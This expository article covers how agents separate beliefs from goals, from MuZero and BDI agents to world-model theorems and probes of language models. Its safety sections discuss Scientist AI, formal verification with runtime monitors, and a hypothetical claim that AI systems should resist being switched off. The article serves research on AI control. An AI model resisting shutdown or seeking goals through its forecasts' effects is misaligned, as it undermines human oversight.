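Suppose the mouse usually takes the cheese door in one room and the nut door in the other. If it turns left, it predicts 0.9 for cheese and 0 for the rest. If it turns right, it predicts 0.9 for nuts and 0 for the rest. With weights of 10, 6 and 2, the value of turning left is 9 and the value of turning right is 5.4, as before. When the weight for cheese drops to 1, the value of turning left drops to 0.9, and the mouse turns right without having to taste the cheese again.

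But if the mouse gets thirsty and the weight for water rises to 20, it still turns left. Its predictions assume that it will take the nut door in the right-hand room, so the value of turning right stays at 5.4 when it could be 18. Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing predictions for several policies and using the highest value for each action. If one of those policies heads for water, the mouse will turn right. If someone swaps the two corridors, however, every set of predictions will be wrong, whereas a mouse with a map has to correct only two entries. In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues found some of the same pattern in people, who adjusted better to a change in rewards than to a change in which places led where.

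MuZero, a program that DeepMind published in 2020, plans with a learned model, but the goal determines what the model contains. One part of its network turns the position on a game board into a list of numbers. Another part predicts how a move would change those numbers and what reward would follow. A third estimates how good the result is and which moves are worth considering. MuZero uses these predictions to search through possible moves. It matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, although AlphaZero had the rules built in and MuZero had to learn how moves change the game.

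MuZero's designers trained its model only to predict reward, value and policy, so the list of numbers it uses to represent a position doesn't have to describe the board. A delivery drone trained this way could ignore the colour of roofs. If its owner later wanted photographs of red roofs, she could write a new reward function, but the model might not contain the colour information that function needs. Jinke He, Thomas Moerland and Frans Oliehoek found in 2023 that MuZero's model was poor at evaluating policies unlike those it had trained on.

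Zhu calls an agent's internal summary *control sufficient* if the agent can do as well with the summary as with its whole history. A summary that is sufficient for some goals may not be sufficient for others. Programs such as Dreamer also learn to reconstruct what they see, so they keep more information that a later goal might need. A model trained only to predict its own next summary can succeed perfectly by giving every situation the same summary, which is useless for choosing actions.

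### Programs with beliefs, desires and intentions

Some designers write the separation into the program by hand. In the 1990s, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. Such an agent keeps a list of facts it takes to be true, a list of things it wants to achieve, and a list of plans it has committed itself to. Its main loop runs as follows:

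1. Look at new events and list the plans that could respond to them.
2. Choose among these options.
3. Add the chosen plans to the intentions.
4. Carry out the next step of an intention.
5. Collect new events from outside.
6. Drop goals and intentions that have succeeded, and those that have become impossible.

When an order comes in, a BDI drone might find two suitable plans, a direct flight and a detour along the river. If it believes the wind is strong, it commits to the detour and doesn't reconsider after every gust. Reconsidering at every step would take too much time, but a drone that never reconsidered would keep trying to deliver a cancelled order. Kinny and Georgeff tested this trade-off in 1991 in a simulated world. Agents that reconsidered often did better than those that stuck to their plans when the world changed fast, but worse when it changed slowly.

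These programs separate beliefs from goals less completely than their name suggests. Rao and Georgeff's agents store beliefs about the current state of the world as explicit facts, but most of their knowledge of what actions achieve is in a library of plans that programmers wrote. A plan for delivering pizza, for example, assumes that lowering the box at the door gets it to the customer. Like the repair program's rule about the plug, the plan is useful only for its original goal unless the agent can also reason about the plan's steps.

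Lloyd and Sears, in *An Architecture for Rational Agents*, use probabilities and utilities. Their agent has a table with a row for each combination of evidence and action and a column for each possible result. Each cell holds the probability of that result, which the agent estimates by counting how often it occurs. The utilities are in a separate last row, so an engineer can change the goal by replacing that row. But the columns also depend on the goal, because she chose them to group states with about the same utility. If she had grouped television programmes by genre and the user started to care about their length, she would need new columns and new counts as well as new utilities.

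### Robots without a map

In the early 1990s, most researchers built robots that turned sensor readings into a model of the world, planned with the model and then moved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that this design was a mistake. He thought models hindered robots and it was better "to use the world as its own model". A robot that looks again has current information, while its model may be out of date or wrong.

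Brooks also argued that researchers were solving the easy part of the problem. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could see and move around, and only a few hundred million more to add language and abstract reasoning. Programs that reasoned well about chairs and boxes could do so because a person had already reduced a messy room to a few relevant facts. Brooks thought that step, deciding what matters in a scene, was most of intelligence.

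Brooks's robots consist of layers that each connect sensors directly to motors. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and another sends it towards distant places. All the layers run at once, and higher layers can override lower ones. No part holds the robot's beliefs or its goals. Brooks could test each layer in a real office before adding the next, and if a higher layer failed, the robot would still avoid the walls.

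One of these robots, Herbert, collected empty drinks cans from desks. Its hand closed whenever something came between its fingers, and its arm pulled back whenever the hand was holding something. Herbert did not need to represent that it had found a can. If a person put one in its hand, it carried on as if it had picked the can up itself. A robot following a plan might have had to work out what had gone wrong.

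Brooks's case is strong for a robot with a fixed job whose sensors show it what it needs to know, but weaker when the relevant facts are hidden. No sensor reading in the tiger problem shows where the tiger is, so an agent that never remembered a report could not do well. Remembering places also helps a robot whose owner can send it to different ones. Maja Matarić, who worked with Brooks, built a robot called Toto that learned landmarks and could return to them, though she spread its map across many simple behaviours instead of storing it in one place. The first Roomba vacuum cleaners from iRobot, a company Brooks co-founded, wandered around without a map, but later models build one, and owners can tell them to clean only the kitchen.

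### What a separate model costs

A planner looks for the action with the best predicted result, so it tends to choose actions whose results the model overestimates. Suppose the drone compares 100 routes that would all take 20 minutes, and its predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The route that looks fastest will have a predicted time of about 15 minutes on average, so the drone will usually arrive about five minutes later than predicted. That does little harm when the routes are equally good. But if the model leaves out a power line, the drone may choose a route through it because that route looks shorter.

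Bengio and colleagues call such errors "false treasures", which exist only in the model. They attribute them to models that use only one explanation of the data. If two explanations fit equally well and one implies that a route is dangerous, the planner should give the danger some probability. An agent can also limit the damage by carrying out only the first step of its plan and then replanning, which Zhu describes as a common method. This works for small errors that accumulate, but not if the first step is disastrous.

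Planning also takes time. With four possible moves at each step, there are about a million sequences of ten moves and about a trillion of twenty. A good search examines only a small fraction of these, but a stored policy needs only one lookup. Some designers compromise by using the model as a simulator to train a policy. The resulting agent acts quickly and needs fewer real flights, but it has to train again when the reward changes.

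The model can be hard to learn. Bengio and colleagues note that planning with a model works best in games and simulators, where the programmer supplies the rules, and has been less successful where the agent has to learn them. Trial and error with real robots is slow and breaks things. Videos are plentiful, but they rarely record what the people or machines were trying to do at each moment. A model trained on them can predict what usually happens next, but a planner needs to know what would happen if it did something else.

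A model's predictions may also be accurate overall but miss details that matter for the agent's goal. A pedestrian might fill only a few pixels of the drone's camera image, so a model could predict nearly every pixel correctly and still leave her out. Zhu therefore recommends also judging a model by how well an agent acts with it, and points out that errors about places the agent visits can matter more than larger errors elsewhere.

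### World-model agents in late 2026

Recent designs often train one network to do both jobs. Zhu, writing in October 2026, starts from the probability that an agent with history *h* and goal *g* takes action *a* and then observes *o*:

$$p(o, a \mid h, g) = \pi(a \mid h, g)\; p(o \mid h, a, g)$$

The first factor is a policy and the second is a world model. A network that learns to predict long records of actions and observations learns both. The policy must depend on *g*, since different goals require different actions, but the world model usually doesn't have to, because wind pushes a drone the same way wherever it is trying to go. So beliefs and goals can have separate roles in the mathematics even when a single network handles both.

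Robot designers have a practical reason to combine beliefs and goals in one network. A command to a robot arm may consist of only seven numbers, while a camera image has hundreds of thousands of values, so predicting the next image gives the network much more to learn from. Researchers call the result a *world-action model*. One of these, Fast-WAM, learns to predict both video and actions but doesn't predict video when it controls a robot. According to Zhu, it performs about as well as models that generate both. Much of the benefit of learning a world model may therefore come from training rather than from consulting the model before each action. But a robot that doesn't consult its model can't use it to work out what to do when the reward changes.

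Some web agents, such as WebDreamer and WebWorld, use a separate simulator to predict what a click would do, while others train this ability into the language model that chooses the click. General-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude have also begun to control robots. Zhu cautions that a model trained to continue text may not reliably predict the effects of unfamiliar actions or what will happen over long periods.

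### A predictor with no goals

If beliefs and goals can be separated, an engineer could build a system with beliefs but no goals. Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, *Scientist AI*, in 2025. One part generates theories that explain its data, and weights each by how simple it is and how well it fits. Another part answers questions with probabilities averaged over the theories. LawZero, the organisation Yoshua Bengio founded to develop the system, designs it on the principle that understanding can be separated from any preference about how the world turns out.

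"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" defines an AI as having a goal if it prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A program that learns to label pictures as accurately as possible has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers count one label twice as heavily as the others. The paper argues that an AI threatens human control only if it combines intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI, the system it proposes, is meant to have no goals, and it acts only by answering questions.

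A system built without a utility function may still acquire goals from its training. It might imitate the people whose writing it learns from, or learn to choose answers for their effects if its trainers reward those effects. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to prevent both. Suppose someone writes online that AI systems should resist being switched off. The training data would record that this person made the claim, and the predictor would have to explain why they made it, for example by the writer's aims. The predictor would estimate separately whether the claim was true, and it would not learn to continue the text as the writer would.

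To keep a predictor from developing goals about the effects of its predictions, its designers must not let any part of its training depend on what happened after people used a prediction. The predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but the designers must not reward it for those effects. They also must not choose between two saved versions of the predictor by checking which one's published forecasts turned out better.

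The paper then proves an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Here *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores, before training makes some more common than others. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times as common, the limit is one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect both numbers to be small, because a dangerous predictor would have to play down the same harm in many separate answers, and training does not reward that. Their reasoning is plausible, but they have not measured either number for a real system. They also specify what converting the training data must achieve,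 but give no method for doing it.

The proof does not cover misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that someone builds on top of the predictor. Agents are the most important of these exceptions because most customers want them. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio said an agent can be built by using the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal safely, then choosing an action based on those estimates. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the resulting system, in which an outer program receives the goal, makes the plan and proposes actions.

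Like the planning drone, this system keeps beliefs in one part and the goal in another, and it has the same weakness. An outer program that searches thousands of actions for the highest probability of success will tend to find actions that the predictor is wrong about. According to the 2025 proposal, asking the system for plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents. As a safeguard, the predictor would also estimate how much each action or answer raises the chance of serious harm, and the system would refuse if the increase was too large.

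*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on LessWrong, objects that even answers can be dangerous. A system asked how to cure cancer might describe a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it. The safeguard is meant to catch such answers, but it works only if the predictor recognises the harm. The post also argues that a system can't learn about causes from observation alone, because a correlation may have several explanations. A commenter replies that some assumptions are easy to supply, such as that causes come before their effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The training data can also include experiments that other people have done. The system could therefore learn about causes without acting, but it would depend on others to run new experiments.

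Self-fulfilling predictions are another difficulty. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, whereas the bank may survive if the system predicts that it is sound. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy alone can't decide between them. The 2025 proposal suggests forecasting what would happen if the system had no effect on the world, but people who plan to act on a forecast may need to know what will happen when they do. In the 2026 version, the outer program chooses between such forecasts using rules that people can inspect. Those rules have to rank the outcomes, so they partly serve as a utility function.

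Critics also worry that the system will arrive too late. According to Wiblin, LawZero has raised about $35 million, while a version that could rival the leading models would cost billions.

### Checking plans against a world model

Another proposal uses a separate world model to check what an agent does, regardless of how the agent works internally. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) combines a world model with a *safety specification*, which defines what effects the AI may have, and a *verifier*, which proves that the AI's outputs meet the specification if the world model is accurate. For example, an engineer needs a world model to check that a drone never drops a box on a pedestrian, because she has to predict where boxes and pedestrians will go. She could check without one that the drone never descends faster than five metres per second, because that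 rule concerns only the drone's commands.

Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone can't provide enough assurance, because testers may miss a serious fault and the world may change after the tests. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. The rate is now below 0.4% per decade because engineers have a better theory of how bridges behave.

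In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this approach only moves the problem to the world model, which someone must still show matches the world. Andrew Dickson makes a similar point in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, using the Mars rover Perseverance. Engineers could verify that the landing software would run as designed, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

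A reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, accepts that every guarantee is about a model but argues that the model doesn't have to be exact. For example, it can include an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. A proof that relies on this limit is sound if the temperature does stay below it. A separate monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler, more cautious system when they disagree. The cautious system has to be able to recover from whatever state the main system leaves it in, so the verifier may need to check only a short period ahead.

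Broad statements are easier to get right, but they also rule out more good plans. Suppose the safety specification allows at most a 5% chance of dropping a pizza in traffic, and the drone's map is in fact right 97% of the time. If the world model guarantees only that the map is right at least 85% of the time, the verifier can't approve the flight, and the drone stays at the depot even though the flight would have been safe enough.

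## Must a capable agent contain a world model, whether or not one was built in?

An engineer can build a drone without a world model and train it by trial and error. But if the drone learns to do many different jobs well, its behaviour has to depend on how the city it flies in works. Several theorems use this fact to show that a world model can be reconstructed from an agent's policy, without looking inside the agent. How much of the model can be reconstructed depends on how competent the agent is and at which tasks.

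### The good regulator theorem

The oldest theorem of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. They thought this applied to the brain, which has to control what happens to its owner. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* (2024) notes that the 1970 paper has more than 1,700 citations, and that people still debate whether it proves its title's claim.

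In Conant and Ashby's setup, a system's state and a regulator's action together determine an outcome. A regulator is successful if its outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, which means roughly that they vary as little as possible. Such a regulator produces only one outcome in each state. If a heating system sometimes produced a warm room and sometimes a hot one in the same weather, it could make the temperature steadier by always producing whichever is more common overall. Several actions may lead to the same outcome, but the simplest successful regulator always uses the same one in a given state. Its actions are then a function of the system's state, and for Conant and Ashby this makes it a model of the system.

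This is a very weak sense of "model". A heater that stayed on in all weathers would qualify if that kept the temperature steadiest. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a regulator that copied the state would also qualify. He adds that the proof assumes the regulator knows the state perfectly, so the regulator has nothing to infer. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some successful regulators are not models, but considered these unnecessarily complex.

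Low entropy is also an odd measure of success. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that does nothing gets the same filthy streets every day, so it counts as better than one that tries to clean them and sometimes fails. Wentworth replied that we can define the outcome so that its entropy is lowest exactly when expected utility is highest, but he agreed that the original proof doesn't cover this.

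### When memory must contain a belief

Wentworth replaced the theorem with one about memory. An agent receives some information, keeps part of it, and only later finds out what decision it faces. He assumes that the agent decides optimally and remembers as little as it can while doing so. He also assumes that the possible decisions are varied enough that whenever two sets of evidence justify different probabilities, at least one decision has a different best answer for each. Under these assumptions, the agent's memory must contain exactly the information in the probabilities that Bayes's rule would give the agent.

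In the tiger problem, a counter with five states was enough because the penalty never changed. Suppose instead that the agent learns the penalty for opening the tiger's door only after hearing all its reports. It can then open a door, hoping for the prize of 10, or open neither and get nothing. If one side leads by one report, the agent should open the other door only if the penalty is less than about 57. The limit is 321 for a lead of two and 1,820 for three. If the penalty could be anything, the agent therefore has to remember the exact lead, although it can forget the order of the reports.

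Even so, it could store the number 2 instead of the probability 0.970. Wentworth's theorem determines what information the memory contains but not its form. An agent with spare memory could also keep the full list of reports and compute nothing until it had to choose.

### Beliefs that an observer assigns

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) changed what it means to have a model and proved that, under their definition, every good regulator has one. They call a regulator good if, from some starting point, it keeps things within acceptable limits forever. Such a regulator has a model in the sense that an observer can assign a belief to each of its internal states, so that the beliefs change sensibly as the regulator senses its surroundings. These beliefs are lists of possibilities, without probabilities.

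A thermostat that should keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees turns the heating on at 19 and off at 21. The room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. Someone who believed the room was at 19 or 20 while the heating was on would expect 20 or 21 next, and if the sensor then read 21, she would conclude that the room was at 21. The thermostat switches to "off", which stands for 20 or 21. Its new belief is vaguer than hers but still true, which the theorem allows.

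A doorstop is a good regulator too, since it keeps a door open. It has only one internal state, so an observer can assign it only one, unchanging belief, that the door is in a position from which it will stay open. At the other extreme, a detective rules out suspects as she finds clues, and the beliefs an observer assigns to her under the theorem would reflect what she has learned. Virgo and colleagues use this range to explain why some robots do their jobs with no apparent model, since the model an observer can assign them may be trivial.

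The observer also has to choose what counts as the agent and what its goal is, so another observer might assign the same thermostat different beliefs. Virgo and colleagues build on Dennett's intentional stance, and their theorem shows that an observer can always take this stance toward a good regulator, even if the mechanism inside is only a switch, as it is in the thermostat.

### Finding where an agent switches

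The thermostat works only while its surroundings stay the same. Levine imagines connecting it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so that it cools a room that is already cold. An agent that could cope with any such change would need to track what causes what. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved this for a broad class of decisions.

Their method is to change the environment gradually and find the point at which the agent switches from one action to another. Levine illustrates it with an agent that chooses between two treatments, when a hidden variable determines which one works. To add some numbers, suppose a medical program treats simulated patients. Drug A cures bacterial infections and drug B cures viral ones, and the program's utility is 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. It normally prescribes drug A. An experimenter now makes a fraction α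 of the infections viral, whatever they would have been, and tells the program what α is. If *p* is the normal share of bacterial infections, the share is now (1 − α)*p*, and the program should switch to drug B when this falls below 1/2. Suppose it switches at α = 0.375. Then

$$(1-0.375)\,p = \tfrac12, \qquad \text{so } p = 0.8$$

The experimenter has found the probability that the program's choices imply without asking for it or looking at the code, but she had to know the utility function. If the program assigned twice as much utility to curing a bacterial infection as to curing a viral one, the same switch would imply a probability of only 0.53.

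Similar tests can show whether the program distinguishes causes from effects. Suppose it treats a fever as evidence of a bacterial infection. If the experimenter produces fevers with a heat lamp and includes that fact in the program's input, the program should not treat those fevers as evidence of infection. If it doesn't, it is treating fever as an effect of infection rather than a cause.

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent chooses optimally under every such change, one can work out from its choices the exact causal relationships and probabilities of everything that affects its utility. If its regret is small instead of zero, the errors in the recovered model are roughly proportional to the regret. The theorem has rare exceptions, such as a variable that affects how widely outcomes vary but not their average. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to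 choose well after any such change.

The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the relevant part of the environment, such as choosing a drug, since the choice doesn't change which infection the patient has. It doesn't cover steering a drone, because the first turn changes where the drone will be when it makes the second.

### Many goals in one world

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents that do affect their surroundings, and vary the goal instead of the world. A goal in their theorem is a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order, such as reaching a certain place and taking a certain action there. The number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault, so it has to judge which is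 more likely to work.

An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal, up to some depth *n*, is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The world must have a finite number of states, which the agent can see, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other. Actions can have random results, but their probabilities must not change over time. Let *p* be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy determines an estimate of *p* whose error is at most

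$$|\hat p - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a probability of 1/2 and an agent with a failure rate of 0 on goals up to depth 101, the error is at most about 0.07. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 has the same limit if the goals go up to depth 1,001. So even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could must encode an accurate model, provided it maintains that success rate on long enough goals.

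The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose we want to know how often the pizza drone reaches the bridge when it flies north from the water tower in gusty wind. We give it a goal with two alternatives. If its first move is left, it must then make ten attempts and reach the bridge at most *k* times. If its first move is right, it must make ten attempts and reach the bridge more than *k* times. It can always return to the tower for another attempt, so only the wind affects the number of successes. The best the drone can do is choose the more likely alternative. If the true probability is 0.7, the chances are:

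| *k* | At most *k* successes | More than *k* successes | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | right |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | right |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | left |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | left |

The drone switches at *k* = 7. Richens and colleagues subtract a half from *k* and divide by the number of attempts, which gives an estimate of 0.65. With 50 attempts, the drone would switch at 35 and the estimate would be 0.69. Each attempt adds two sub-goals and the first move adds one, so 50 attempts make a goal of depth 101. We need to know only the drone's first move for each *k*, so we don't have to watch it fly.

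A drone with a failure rate of 0.5 could choose the less likely alternative when the chances are fairly close. With ten attempts, it might switch anywhere from *k* = 6 to *k* = 8, so our estimate could range from 0.55 to 0.75.

The method uses no measurements of the wind, so the information must come from the drone's policy. Richens and colleagues compare the method to planning, which finds a policy from a world model and a goal, whereas theirs finds the world model from the policy and the goals. The method avoids the difficulty of telling Ann's beliefs from Bea's because we set the agent's goals ourselves and assume that it pursues them competently.

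An agent that can pursue many goals in one world may know less about causes than one that can adapt to changes in the world. Richens and colleagues give the example of two variables that are related within a single time step. An agent can plan perfectly without knowing which variable affects the other, but it must know this to predict what happens when someone interferes with one of them.

### Agents that look one step ahead

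An agent doesn't need a world model if it only has to succeed at its next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for every one-step goal, its choices don't let us bound any of the probabilities. To reach the bridge in one move, the drone only has to pick the move most likely to get there. It would make the same choice whether the chances were 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.3 and 0.2. If every move had the same chance, any choice would be optimal and would reveal nothing about that chance.

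Richens and colleagues present their main theorem as a challenge to Brooks's view that robots can do without models. But the theorem doesn't apply to a robot like Herbert, which performed only one task.

### An experiment with agents that had models

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, repeating the training ten times for each amount. Using goals up to depth 50, the method recovered the probabilities with an average error of 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of the goal depth that the agents could handle well. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them.

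Longer goals reduced the error only up to a point. For the most experienced agents, raising the maximum goal depth from 10 to 100 cut the error from 0.066 to 0.032, but raising it to 600 cut the error only to 0.031. The remaining error presumably came mostly from the agents' own mistakes about the world.

All the agents in this experiment were model-based, although the method used only their policies. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model that an agent already has. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model would acquire one.

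### Random policies and simpler goals

The main theorem assumes that an agent always takes the same action in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random. If the drone is such an agent, we look for the value of *k* at which it becomes more likely to turn left than right. This works only if the failure rate is below 0.5, because a drone that chose between left and right by tossing a coin would, without any information about the wind, succeed at least half as often as the best possible drone. The guarantee is also weaker. In the earlier example with a probability of 1/2, a failure rate of 0 and goals of depth 101, the largest possible error rises from 0.07 to about 0.11.

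Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. "At most seven successes in ten" covers hundreds of sequences of hits and misses, but a goal can instead offer a choice between just two sequences. Suppose that in stronger wind the drone reaches the bridge 30% of the time. It should bet on three misses in a row (0.343) rather than one hit (0.3), but on one hit rather than four misses in a row (0.240). We can work out from these two choices that the probability of a hit is between about 0.28 and 0.32. An agent that handles only goals of this kind has to be competent at far fewer things, but its policy still determines the model.

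### When the agent can't see everything

Cifuentes also proves that the theorem holds even if every place looks the same to the agent. The goals are still about where the drone really is, so it can achieve one without knowing that it has. It has no deadline and can fly at random until it has made its ten attempts. But it must start with the right move, and to do that for every *k* it needs information about the wind, even if it could never have gathered that information itself. If the goals were about what the drone sees, it could be optimal while knowing nothing about the wind. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the drone had to achieve its goals quickly.

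In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves that a capable agent with goals about what it will observe needs a memory resembling a belief state. Suppose the agent has to bet on whether its next observation will be a doorstep. After one history the chance is 80%, and after another it is 20%. If the agent is in the same memory state after both, it must bet the same way, or with the same probabilities if it bets at random. Averaged over the two histories, its chance of winning will be 50%, which is 37.5% lower than the 80% it could achieve. An agent that does better than this must be in different memory states after the two histories.

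Nayebi's theorems require an agent to do well only on average, so they still apply if it fails at some goals. But they apply only to differences that the goals test. If two different hidden worlds produce exactly the same observations, the agent's success at predicting observations can't show which one it is in.

### Recoverable or represented

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Their theorem supports this in the sense that every sufficiently general agent has learned how its world works, for the worlds and goals the theorem covers. An engineer can still train such an agent with a model-free method, and the theorem doesn't show that the agent would have a world model separate from its policy. Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

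Suppose the drone with a map and the drone with a table behave identically, because the table lists an action for every goal and history. The extraction method would recover the same probabilities from both, but no part of the table is a map. Like Cummins's directions, the table carries information that isn't written in it. The theorem therefore shows that both drones have implicit beliefs about the wind, but not that either has explicit ones.

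Such a table would be too large to build. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 combinations of state and action. A single sub-goal can be to reach any set of these, and there are 2<sup>100</sup> sets, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. A world model needs only 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities. A real agent that could handle all these goals would need a more compact way to store what it knows, and a world model with a planner is an obvious candidate. This is a good reason to expect something like a model inside a very general agent, but it isn't part of the proof. The proof uses only about *n* goals for each probability, and a far smaller table could cover those.

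The theorem also assumes that the world never changes, so it can't show whether the agent would revise its information as it would a belief. If a new building sheltered the water tower from the wind, the drone with the map would have far less to correct than the drone with the table. But the two had identical policies before the change, so nobody could have predicted from those policies alone which would adapt faster.

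The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds, so the model it recovers has to be roughly true, whereas beliefs can be false. If a drone's map marks a highway as a customer's address, the drone will fail at some deliveries, and the theorem may then guarantee little about its model. For this case, Richens and colleagues offer a variant that assumes the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own world model. The method then recovers that model, including its mistakes. This could help an engineer find the error in the map, but only if she already knew that the drone had a world model and acted on it.

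A recovered model could be useful even if the agent has no separate part that holds it. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting models from capable agents to check whether plans are safe, especially in settings that people can't model well. Such a model might supply the predictions that Dalrymple and colleagues' verifier needs. The engineer would still have to describe the states she cares about, because the method gives the agent goals about those states. The model might also leave out rare accidents. If a gust has a one in a thousand chance of blowing the drone into traffic, perfect performance on goals up to depth 101 guarantees only that the estimate is within about 0.0045 of the true probability, so the recovered model could assign the accident a probability of zero.

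## Do trained neural networks hold beliefs that guide what they do?

The theorems about capable agents use only an agent's behaviour, so they can't show whether some separate part of the agent holds its beliefs. With a neural network, researchers can look for such a part directly, because they can record and change any number inside it while it runs. Their usual tool is a *probe*, a small separate model trained to read a chosen quantity from the network's internal activity. If a neural network flew the pizza drone, for example, an engineer could record the network's activity at thousands of known locations and train a probe to work out the drone's location from that activity alone. If the probe also worked on new flights, she would know that the network contained information about the drone's location, but not whether it used that information to steer.

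### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal representation in a language model should meet before we call it a belief:

- *Accuracy*: what the probe reads is mostly true, on subjects the model should know about.
- *Coherence*: the readings are consistent. If the model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rewording a sentence should make no difference.
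- *Uniformity*: the same probe works on different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on the representation to decide what to write.

A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

A probe can be accurate on the statements it is tested on without detecting truth. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were good at telling true statements from false ones, but none of the statements contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had presumably learned some other property that went with truth in the original statements. Such properties are hard to rule out because researchers can only test a probe on uncontroversial statements, and nearly all the true ones will also be easy to verify online, for example. Checking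 that a probe's outputs are coherent doesn't rule them out either, since what most Westerners believe may be about as consistent as the truth.

A probe can show that a network contains some information, but the information might have no effect on the output. To test whether the network uses it, a researcher has to change how the network represents it and see whether the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. The model recommends the umbrella. The researcher then changes the activity that seems to mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, so that it marks the sentence as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

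The effect of such an edit also depends on the model's goal. A model that was trying to get its user wet would have recommended the apple even without the edit. So the researcher has to know or assume the model's goal before she can tell whether an edit had the effect that a change of belief should have.

A representation that met all four conditions would be close to an explicit belief, since an engineer could read it and change it. It would also have to serve different goals, which experiments on single-task networks can't test.

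### Board positions and hidden states

The best-known early experiments used the board game Othello. According to Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Kenneth Li and colleagues showed in 2023 that a network trained only to predict Othello moves develops a representation of the board that affects its predictions. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in the same year that a linear probe, which only adds up the network's activity with fixed weights, can read this board. A probe this simple can do little calculation, so the network must have computed most of the board state itself, which is good evidence that it represents the board explicitly.

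The moves of an Othello game determine the position exactly, so the network did not need probabilities. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, only to predict the next symbol in a sequence. They then looked for belief states in these networks.

One of their examples shows why such a network might not need to keep a full belief state. Suppose a source endlessly repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit (0 or 1), and an observer starts reading at an unknown point. If she sees "0, 1", she knows that the random digit comes next. If she sees "1, 0", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, she gives the next digit a 50% chance of being 0. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 25%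 chance of being 0 in the second. A network that stored only its forecast for the next digit would lose this difference, though a transformer could work it out again later because it can look back at the whole sequence.

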